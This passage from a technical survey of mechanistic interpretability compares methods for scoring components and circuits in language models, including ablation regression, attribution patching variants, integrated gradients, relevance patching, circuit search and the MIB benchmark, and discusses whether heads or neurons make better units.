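1. Pick a random subset containing a fixed share of the components, such as 5%. Set their weights to zero and record the model's output, which here is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of a wrong one.
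2. Repeat this for many thousands of random subsets.
3. Use least squares to fit a constant and one score per component, so that the scores of the components still present add up to the recorded output as closely as possible.
4. Ablate new random subsets and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

The scores depend on how much of the model each ablation removes. Suppose an analyst removes heads A and B independently, each with probability p. If either head is enough, the output averages 4 when A is present and 4(1 − p) when it is absent, so A's score is 4p. Removing each head half the time gives 2, the same as the Shapley value. Removing each 5% of the time gives only 0.2, close to the 0 found by removing A alone. If both heads are needed, A's score at 5% is 3.8. Regression on ablations that remove few components can therefore still give redundant components almost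 no credit.

Shah and colleagues tested COAR mainly on image classifiers, including a ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They divided this network into 22,720 convolutional filters and fitted the scores on 100,000 random ablations, each of 5% of the filters. On unseen subsets of the same size, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs. Adding up the effects of removing each filter individually gave 0.34, the best result among the four alternatives they tried. These correlations correspond to about 42% and 12% of the variance explained.

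A likely reason is that each test removed 1,136 filters at once. COAR estimates a filter's effect in a model that has lost about that many others, while single removal estimates it in an intact model. COAR still did better with a fifth as many ablations, about 20,000, so its advantage doesn't come just from using more computation. Removing every filter individually takes 22,720 runs.

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues applied COAR to two language models. For GPT-2, the components were 64,512 individual weight vectors, and the output was the model's average margin over the tokens in a short story. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the components were 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors, and the task was answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. They fitted both sets of scores on ablations of 2.5% of the components.

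| Model | Examples | Ablations used for fitting | Correlation, 5% ablated | 2.5% ablated | 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,000 stories | 200,000 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Phi-2 | 500 questions | 100,000 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

A sum of separate scores therefore predicts much of the effect of random ablations on a language model. GPT-2's output may be easier to predict because it is an average over many tokens. The appendix doesn't compare COAR with single removals, so it is unclear whether COAR's large advantage on images also holds for text. A high average correlation over random subsets is also weak evidence about particular subsets, such as the three Name Movers, which random sampling would seldom remove together.

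### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

For a small enough group, an analyst can test every combination. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this for groups of 12 neurons, each with 4,096 subsets. The study was prompted by a demonstration from the interpretability company Goodfire, which accompanied Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that researchers can understand most neurons in large models directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

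In Yavuz's account of Goodfire's demonstration, the model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. Answering requires identifying the hero, Simba, and then his father's killer. Removing a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers, which is a proper control, left "Scar" at 0.91, so the result shows that the group matters. Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary and whether other neurons could have the same effect. Yavuz's experiments used smaller models and different neurons, so they don't test Goodfire's group.

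The first study gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. For each question, Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose removal most affected the answer. Setting all 12 to zero lowered the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The effects of zeroing each neuron separately added up to almost exactly the effect of zeroing them together. Zeroing the group also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

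Despite passing these checks, the neurons did not seem to carry information about any particular capital. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions left the margin unchanged. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a size of about 2.5. Zero ablation had removed a constant that the model relied on to answer. Comparing activations between questions revealed this, which comparing the group with random neurons could not do.

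The second study used two-step questions like the riddle, in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the last token of the full question. Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the model then gave "Simba" a higher logit than "Scar".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
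|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by the 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons that flip "Scar" to "Simba" | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Fewest neurons on other flipped questions | 1–6 | 1–5 | 1–4 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was therefore rarely necessary, and often not unique, but this can happen even when neurons aren't backups for one another. For example, 12 neurons might each lower the margin by 1, whatever the others do. If the original margin is 3.5, any four neurons will flip the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven, and any two sets of seven must overlap. Yavuz's measurements were similar to this example. The effect of a subset was roughly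 proportional to the sum of its neurons' separate effects, though about a fifth smaller. Separate subsets that could each flip the answer existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with an original margin below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this comparison is exploratory.

These neurons were more specific than those in the first study. Intervening on the same 12 neurons typically lowered the margin by 9–18% on other two-step questions, compared with 152–189% on the question they were chosen for. Anything above 100% flips the answer. But inserting activations from an unrelated two-step question still lowered the margin by 85–92%, so much of the effect came from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba". The kind of intervention also mattered. When Yavuz instead zeroed 12 neurons chosen for the effect of zeroing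 them, Qwen3-1.7B again answered "Simba" to the riddle, but it still correctly answered three other questions that the inserted activations had flipped.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons mostly represent related concepts. Yavuz's small groups may have been enough because the models were small and often only slightly preferred the right answer.

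Yavuz's counts also apply only to the 12 neurons selected for each question. The selection favoured neurons with a large individual effect, so it could miss neurons that matter only in combination. If either of two neurons was enough on its own, as with heads A and B, each would have had an effect of zero and might not have been selected.

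## How can thousands of components be scored cheaply?

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component or edge it tests. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but the model has far more edges. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input can receive the output of every component in earlier layers. A head in the second layer, for example, reads from the token encodings and from the first layer's 12 heads and MLP, which makes 14 sources and 42 edges. The edges into all the heads, the MLPs and the logits total 32,491, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports.

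The problem is worse for neurons because there are so many of them. AtP\* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. All these numbers are for one pair of prompts, and an analyst usually wants an average over many pairs.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the counterfactual prompt. Let L(a) be the measured output, such as the logit difference, as a function of that activation, with all later components free to respond. Patching measures L(a′) − L(a). For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

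L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

with the gradient taken at the clean activation. Neel Nanda proposed this estimate in 2022 and called it attribution patching. It takes one run on each prompt to get the activations, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the model, so the cost is the same for ten components as for a billion.

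For a component in the last layer, the gradient is essentially the direction onto which direct logit attribution projects the component's output. For earlier components, the gradient also includes their effects through later components.

The same idea works for edges. The input to a component v is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so patching only the edge from u to v changes v's input by the change in u's output. The estimated effect is that change multiplied by the gradient at v's *input*. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored every edge this way and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They tested this method, edge attribution patching, on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already found by hand. On two of them, its scores separated the circuit's edges from the rest better than a much slower search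 using exact patching.

The estimates were surprisingly inaccurate. On one task, completing Python documentation in a small model, exact patching scores explained only 27% of the variance in the estimates, which tended to be about twice as large as the true effects. A rough ranking was apparently enough to recover most of the edges people had found, though people may also have missed edges or included unnecessary ones.

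### A case where the estimate fails

Attention weights come from a softmax, which is nearly flat when a head already attends almost entirely to one token. Suppose a head splits its attention between "Mary" and "John", and its weight on "Mary" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between the two tokens' attention scores. Copying "Mary" adds 2 to the logit difference and copying "John" subtracts 2, so the head contributes 4p − 2.

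On the clean prompt, s is 6, so p is 0.998 and the contribution is 1.99. Patching in the query from the counterfactual prompt lowers s to −2, which lowers p to 0.119 and the contribution to −1.52. The true effect is therefore −3.51. The gradient at the clean value is 4p(1 − p), or about 0.01. Multiplying it by the change of −8 in s gives an estimate of −0.08, about 2% of the true effect. Attribution patching would therefore rank the head's query near the bottom, even though it determines the answer.

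The estimate can also be too large. If s starts at 0, where the curve is steepest, and rises to 8, the estimate is 8 but the true effect is 2.

Kramár and colleagues worry more about missed components than about false positives. After ranking components by the estimate, an analyst can patch the top few hundred exactly and discard any that don't matter. But finding a component whose estimate is wrongly near zero would require patching every component, which the estimate is meant to avoid.

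### Recomputing attention and dropping layers

Their improved method, AtP\*, has two parts. One handles the softmax. It calculates exactly how the patch would change the attention weights, then multiplies that change by the gradient at those weights, instead of extending the gradient back to the query or key. In the example, the weight on "Mary" falls by 0.878 and the weight on "John" rises by the same amount, which gives the correct answer, −3.51. The estimate is exact here only because everything after the softmax is linear. For all queries and keys together, the correction adds less compute than two extra runs.

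The other part deals with effects that cancel. Say a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the component seems a tenth as important as it is. To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues run one extra backward pass for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

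They tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and compared how many runs each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients, such as patching random subsets or blocks of components, and the two corrections usually helped further. The softmax correction helped most for attention. Dropping layers corrected the scores of a few badly underestimated neurons on single prompt pairs but helped less on averages over many pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. For neurons averaged over many prompts, they recommend the plain version.

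To check for important components that the method still misses, Kramár and colleagues also suggest patching random subsets of the low-ranked components and using the results to calculate a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among them. They evaluated only how well the method ranks components, not whether its estimates of effect size are accurate.

### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

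Hanna and colleagues address flat regions differently, by borrowing integrated gradients, a method for attributing predictions to input tokens. They mix the token encodings of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each mixture, and average the gradients:

score of edge (u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × the sum over k = 1, …, m of the gradient at v's input on mixture k

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and mixture k is k/m clean and the rest counterfactual. The method runs the same backward pass m times, once at each mixture. In experiments, m = 5 was enough.

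In the softmax example, suppose s moves in a straight line from −2 to 6 as the mixture changes. The five gradients average 0.39, and multiplying that average by −8 gives −3.11, or 89% of the true effect. Some mixtures fall on the steep part of the curve, which the gradient at the clean prompt alone would not capture.

Mixing also allows KL divergence to be used as the measure, because its gradient on a mixture is generally not zero. On the clean run, the divergence from the clean output is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and ordinary attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero.

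On six tasks in GPT-2 small, this method found circuits at least as faithful as those from ordinary edge attribution patching. Both methods' circuits overlapped heavily with reference circuits found by causal interventions, even when one was noticeably less faithful. Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap with a known circuit cannot replace running the new circuit and measuring what it does.

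A second version blends the activations inside the model instead of the token encodings. It takes longer because the number of runs also grows with the number of layers. Neither version is quite the original integrated gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the version with blended token encodings multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation. A strict version would multiply the gradient at each step by the change in that step, which gives a different answer if the activation changes unevenly along the way.

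### Replacing the gradient's local rules

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the single backward pass but change what it calculates. Their method, relevance patching, takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The score is still the change in activation multiplied by a coefficient, but the coefficient no longer comes from the true derivative. There are three main changes:

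- **Normalisation.** The backward pass treats the divisor as a constant. Swapping a whole residual stream often changes its direction much more than its length, and a gradient taken at one point predicts this badly.
- **Activation functions.** GPT-2's neurons use a function called GELU, which multiplies the input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. The rule holds this factor fixed, so the slope is the output divided by the input.
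- **Multiplication.** Many newer models multiply two signals inside each MLP. If the signals are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each signal by its gradient and adding the results gives 12. The rule halves the gradient so that the credit adds up to 6.

Relevance patching's rule for activation functions matters most where the ordinary gradient vanishes. At an input of −0.75, GELU outputs −0.17 and its slope is almost exactly zero. If the counterfactual input is 0, the output rises by 0.17. The ordinary gradient predicts nearly no change, while relevance patching correctly predicts 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17. Relevance patching is less accurate for a counterfactual input of 2, where it predicts a change of 0.62 and the true change is 2.12, but this is still much closer than the gradient's estimate of nearly zero.

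Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. These are the correlations for four of them:

| Model | Residual stream: attribution / relevance patching | Attention outputs: attribution / relevance patching | MLP outputs: attribution / relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
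| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

The improvement is largest for MLPs. In GPT-2 small, much of the problem seems to come from the first MLP, which acts as an extension of the token encodings and responds very nonlinearly when a name changes. Attention outputs improved little in most models, and both methods did poorly in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

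The experiments did not use a special rule for attention, so relevance patching would still give −0.08 in the softmax example. One existing rule holds the attention weights constant, but it would give the query a score of zero. This is a serious drawback for the IOI task, where the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing the Name Movers' queries.

### Searching for a circuit and learning a mask

All the methods so far score each edge separately and choose a circuit from the scores. A search can instead test each edge with the previously rejected edges removed. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated such a search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, is the slower method that Syed and colleagues used for comparison. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026)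 describes. At each edge, it substitutes the counterfactual activation and measures the change in the output, usually by KL divergence. If the change is below a chosen threshold, the edge stays removed.

ACDC recovered most of the edges in circuits that researchers had found by hand. But it needs a run for each edge, and the order in which it tests edges can determine which of two interchangeable components it keeps. Syed and colleagues found that using attribution patching to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest, worked better than attribution patching alone.

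Another approach is to learn which edges to keep. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), each edge has a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of its clean activation passes through, with the counterfactual activation making up the rest. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together to keep the output close to the full model's while removing as many edges as possible. This scales to large models, but the experiments on the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama used 32 H100 GPUs, and the resulting circuits can still have hundreds of edges. According to the paper, even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model computes its answer.

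Li and Janson point out that when edge strengths are learned directly, an edge may settle at an intermediate value that suits the task, such as 0.6, which leaves unclear whether to keep or remove it. In their method, uniform gradient sampling, each edge has a probability of being in the circuit. To update that probability, they ablate the edge by a random amount between 0 and 1 and take the gradient with respect to that amount. Averaged over all amounts, this gradient equals the difference between keeping the edge and removing it completely, because integrating a slope gives the total rise. The calculation resembles integrated gradients, except that a random selection of other edges is also missing each time.

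### A common benchmark

Researchers had tested these methods on different tasks with different measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare them. One of its two tracks covers circuits, and the other compares ways of representing concepts, such as learned features and neurons. The circuit track uses four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty.

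The benchmark scores a method over circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them. For a circuit C in a model N, faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every edge ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. If Cₖ is the circuit containing a proportion k of the edges, the two scores are

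circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

circuit–model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. They reward different things. A circuit that leaves out the Negative Name Movers may have a larger logit difference than the model itself. If f were 2 at every size, the performance ratio would be 2, which is excellent, but the distance would be 1, which is terrible. The ratio suits an analyst who wants the components that help with a task, and the distance suits one who wants to reproduce everything the model does.

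These are the distances on the IOI task (lower is better). The last column is for a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform IOI using a circuit they specified in advance. That column gives the probability that a random edge from the true circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
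|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| The same, with average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mixed encodings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, mixed activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
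| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |

The dashes mark combinations that would have taken too much time or memory. Averaged across all tasks and both scores, integrated gradients with mixed encodings did best. Scoring whole components did badly, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, which makes those circuits large. Average activations also did worse than counterfactual ones on the four ordinary models, which is unsurprising because the benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual activations.

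Small distances can be misleading because the integral gives large circuits nearly all the weight. Random scores give a distance near 0.75 because random circuits achieve almost nothing until they include the whole model, and the benchmark draws a straight line between its measurements at 50% and 100% of the edges. Similarly, a method whose circuits failed completely with up to 1% of the edges but were perfect with 2% or more would have a distance of about 0.015. Hanna and colleagues were aiming for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the table could correspond to large differences among the circuits that people might try to understand.

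### Why exact patching does not always win

Exact edge patching does not always do better than attribution patching, which approximates it. The exact version had the lowest distance in GPT-2 small, but it did far worse than its approximations in Qwen-2.5 and worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it was so slow. Exact patching also measures the effect of removing one edge from an intact model, whereas in a circuit, nearly all the other edges are removed too.

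Integrated gradients, though an approximation, can do better than exact patching. In the earlier example, either head A or head B can raise the logit difference by 4 on its own, so exact patching scores each at 0. Let a and b be the strength of each head's signal, from 0 to 1, and let the logit difference be 4(a + b − ab). The gradient with respect to a is 4(1 − b), which is also 0 on the clean prompt. But integrated gradients averages the gradient over mixtures of the two prompts, which weaken both signals together. As b goes from 0 to 1, the gradient averages 2, so each head scores about 2, the same as its Shapley value. A circuit built from these scores would include both heads, which exact patching would leave out.

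This is probably only part of the explanation. Ordinary edge attribution patching would also miss both heads, yet it beat exact patching in Qwen-2.5. Uniform gradient sampling considers edges in combination, but it was not the best method either.

### Combining methods and filtering edges

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran an open competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

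Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. They averaged each edge's scores from ordinary edge attribution patching and both kinds of integrated gradients. They also used scores from integrated gradients to give Edge Pruning, a slow method, a good starting point. Averaging all four sets of scores, including those from Edge Pruning, worked best. On hidden test data for three combinations of model and task, this average was better than integrated gradients alone at finding components that help with the task, raising the mean performance ratio from 1.59 to 1.83. It was no better at reproducing the model's behaviour, as the mean distance stayed at 0.03.

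A second team observed that an edge's score can be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, so they recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and discarded edges with inconsistent signs. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimisation over the whole set. On IOI, the distances were 0.01–0.04 in the four models, each within 0.01 of the best earlier result. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary edge attribution patching.

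The third team scored complete paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method matched the best distance on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02), but its distance in Qwen-2.5 was 0.57, not much better than random. Arad and colleagues think combining methods is promising, though the competition was small and most entries covered only a few of the benchmark's models and tasks.

Relevance patching was not in the competition, but Arora and colleagues, who mainly apply it to individual neurons, later ran it on the benchmark's five tasks for Llama-3.1. Its mean distance was 0.08, against 0.10 for integrated gradients with mixed encodings, and it needed one backward pass instead of several. However, ordinary edge attribution patching also averaged 0.08, doing worse than relevance patching on the harder science questions (0.18 against 0.15) and better on the easier ones (0.11 against 0.15).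 Relevance patching's large advantage in matching exact patching on MLPs therefore hardly shows up when the test is building a circuit from whole heads and MLPs.

### Attribution without a counterfactual prompt

All of these methods except relevance propagation in its original form start from a pair of prompts, and good pairs are hard to construct for ordinary text. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, do without the second prompt. Their method extends direct logit attribution. The answer's unembedding vector is the right one to project onto only at the end of the model. An output from an earlier layer also matters for what later heads and MLPs will do with it, so Jantsch and colleagues adjust the vector as they move backward through the layers:

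vector before a layer = vector after it + that vector passed backward through the layer

A component's score is the dot product of its output with the adjusted vector at its own layer. In the "Nobel Peace" example, the early head would get credit because the adjusted vector includes the direction that activates the later neuron.

The method passes the vector backward by holding most of the model's activations fixed and approximating the softmax with a straight line. It also divides the credit within each component using weights set by hand. In attention, half goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. In the MLPs, the two signals that the model multiplies together get half each. The method uses these weights because an even balance worked reasonably well for both tokens and components. Scores for components alone were best with about 80% of the weight on the parts that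 control what passes through, such as the queries, keys and gates.

On 200 IOI prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the scores of all 1,024 heads had a correlation of 0.80 with those from exact patching, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them have almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise. Among the heads that did have an effect, the rank correlation was 0.91 and the signs always agreed.

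The method is also fast on long prompts. It took 129 seconds on questions about a passage of text, while activation patching took 5,371 seconds.

Its results against other methods that need little compute were mixed. Jantsch and colleagues removed the highest-ranked heads and neurons to see how much the model's confidence fell, then kept only those components to see how much confidence remained. On recall of facts, their method scored 123.5 on the two tests combined, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching. On IOI, it scored 86.9 and attribution patching scored 84.4, but simply ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9. One reason may be that the method traces the logit of a single token. It therefore gives a component no credit for lowering the logits of competing answers.

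Leaving out the counterfactual prompt also changes what the scores mean. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts, so, like exact patching, it excludes whatever the prompts share. Layer-wise target propagation scores a component's entire output. It can therefore identify components that patching with a well-matched pair of prompts would miss, but it doesn't separate what makes the model predict "Mary" over "John" from what makes it predict a name at all.

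## What should count as a component?

All of these methods score a list of components that the analyst supplies. The model's arithmetic does not determine that list, because the same output can be split exactly in different ways that give different scores. Suppose a layer adds the vector (3, 1) to the residual stream, and the direction (1, −1) favours "Mary" over "John". The layer's score is the dot product of the two, which is 2. Splitting its output into (3, 0) and (0, 1) gives the parts scores of 3 and −1, while splitting it into (2, 2) and (1, −1) gives scores of 0 and 2.

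Attention heads and MLP neurons come from the transformer's design, and training doesn't require each one to have a single function. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that some neurons have several unrelated roles. Researchers have therefore also tried dividing models into learned features, directions in activation space and pieces of the weights.

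### Attention heads

Attention heads are useful units because only attention moves information between token positions, GPT-2 small has just 144 heads, and an analyst can see where each one attends. But the name "head 9.9" is ambiguous, because the head runs at every token position and reads the residual stream separately for its queries, keys and values.

Wang and colleagues treated a head at each position as a separate unit, which let them say that the S-Inhibition Heads act at END and kept the circuit small. This choice also tied the circuit to prompts with a fixed layout, since ordinary text has no S2 or END. Removing a head at every position tests a claim that could apply to any text, but it also removes whatever else the head was doing in the prompt.

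A head's queries, keys and values can have different sources, and the weights give some evidence of this. In GPT-2 small, a head reads the stream through three matrices and writes through a fourth, each of which uses only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how far the dimensions that one head writes to overlap with those that a later head reads from. The measure is

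overlap = the sum of cos²θᵢ for i = 1, …, 64

where the θᵢ are the angles between the two subspaces. It is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random subspaces would have an average overlap of 64²/768, or about 5.3.

The 20 largest overlaps between outputs and queries included those from S-Inhibition Head 8.10 to Name Mover 9.6 and to two Backup Name Movers. Previous Token Heads overlapped strongly with the *keys* of Induction Heads, as the standard explanation of induction requires. For values, only one of the 20 largest overlaps joined two heads with known roles. Treating a head as a single unit would merge these three patterns. The measure doesn't depend on a choice of prompts, but it shows only that one head is well placed to influence another, not that it does so on a given sentence.

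A head can also carry several pieces of information. The S-Inhibition Heads send both a position signal and a token signal, which Mueller and colleagues tried to separate in the concept-locating part of their benchmark. They fitted a formula that predicts the logit difference from whether each signal matches the prompt. Then they swapped parts of the heads' outputs between prompts and compared the results with the formula's predictions. When they could assign only whole heads, the best division assigned heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 to the position signal and head 8.10 to the token signal, with mean squared errors of 2.45 and 2.82. Using learned directions within the heads lowered the errors to 2.20 and 2.08. The signals therefore don't divide neatly by head, although the finer division still leaves a typical error of over 1.4 logits.

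The opposite problem is one job spread over several heads. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for the position signal in GPT-2 small with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction in activation space and swaps only the part of the activation along it. They counted how often a swap between prompts with different name orders changed the model's answer as it should. The success rate was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 48% in that layer's combined attention output, but 0% in each of its heads individually. For heads 8.6 and 8.10 together, it was below 20%.

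These rates make the heads' contributions look more even than they are. A swap counts as a success only if the answer changes, so a head that supplies a fifth of the signal scores 0%, the same as a head that supplies none. Wang and colleagues instead measured changes in the logit difference and found separate effects for heads 8.6 and 8.10.

### MLP neurons

The main argument for counting neurons as components is that an MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's input separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). But if we rotate the axes so that (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0), apply the function and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. Because the choice of axes changes what the layer computes, researchers call the neurons a privileged basis.

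The coordinates of the MLP's *output* have no such status. Ignoring some details of normalisation, we could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from and write to it, and get identical predictions. A single active neuron in Llama 3.1 8B writes a vector with 4,096 coordinates, most of them presumably nonzero, so an analyst who scores output coordinates may need thousands of them to describe what one neuron did.

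In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues measured how much the choice of component matters. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like" and measured its preference for "does" over "do". The sentences came from four templates, which differ in what separates the subject from the verb. For each template, they ranked units on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, kept the highest-ranked units as the circuit, and ablated all other units of the same kind by replacing them with their averages. They tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. A good circuit preserves the model's preference when the other units are ablated, and ablating the circuit itself leaves little of that preference.

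When Arora and colleagues ranked units by integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar performance, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. When they switched to relevance patching, the gap with SAEs closed, and about 200 neurons (counting a neuron at two token positions as two) gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Neurons also made compact circuits when they ranked units without counterfactual prompts, and results in two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

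A circuit with few neurons can still be hard to read because of the number of connections among them. Arora and colleagues also scored the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, and needed roughly 100,000 connections to preserve over 80% of the preference.

Arora and colleagues' case study uses questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Earlier work had traced this kind of reasoning in a different model using learned features. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, 257 neurons had high scores on the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues selected 23 of them whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, matching the earlier work: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

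Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 test questions. This is strong evidence that some neurons have recognisable roles. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and picked a multiplier for each group, and the roles of the other 234 neurons are unexplained. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

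An October 2026 study, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, describes a smaller agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, made up of 18 neurons and one attention head. In "The keys to the cabinet", ten neurons at "keys" strengthen the signal that the subject is plural. Head 13.7 carries this signal to "cabinet", where eight more neurons raise or lower the logits of the verb forms.

On average, the model prefers the right verb by 3.48 in log probability. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 78% of this preference. Exchanging them between singular and plural sentences moved the preference 83% of the way to its value on the other sentence. Applying both interventions to the head and all the MLP neurons in the relevant layers, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raised these figures only to 83% and 88%. On 80 pairs based on sentences from Wikipedia, the circuit's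 figures were 73% and 82%.

The researchers don't consider this the complete mechanism, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry agreement information. They also say that selecting the 18 neurons involved several judgement calls. Neurons were in one respect more stable than heads in this model. During training, head 13.7 replaced two heads in layer 15 in carrying the signal, while many of the same neurons stayed involved and began feeding the new head.

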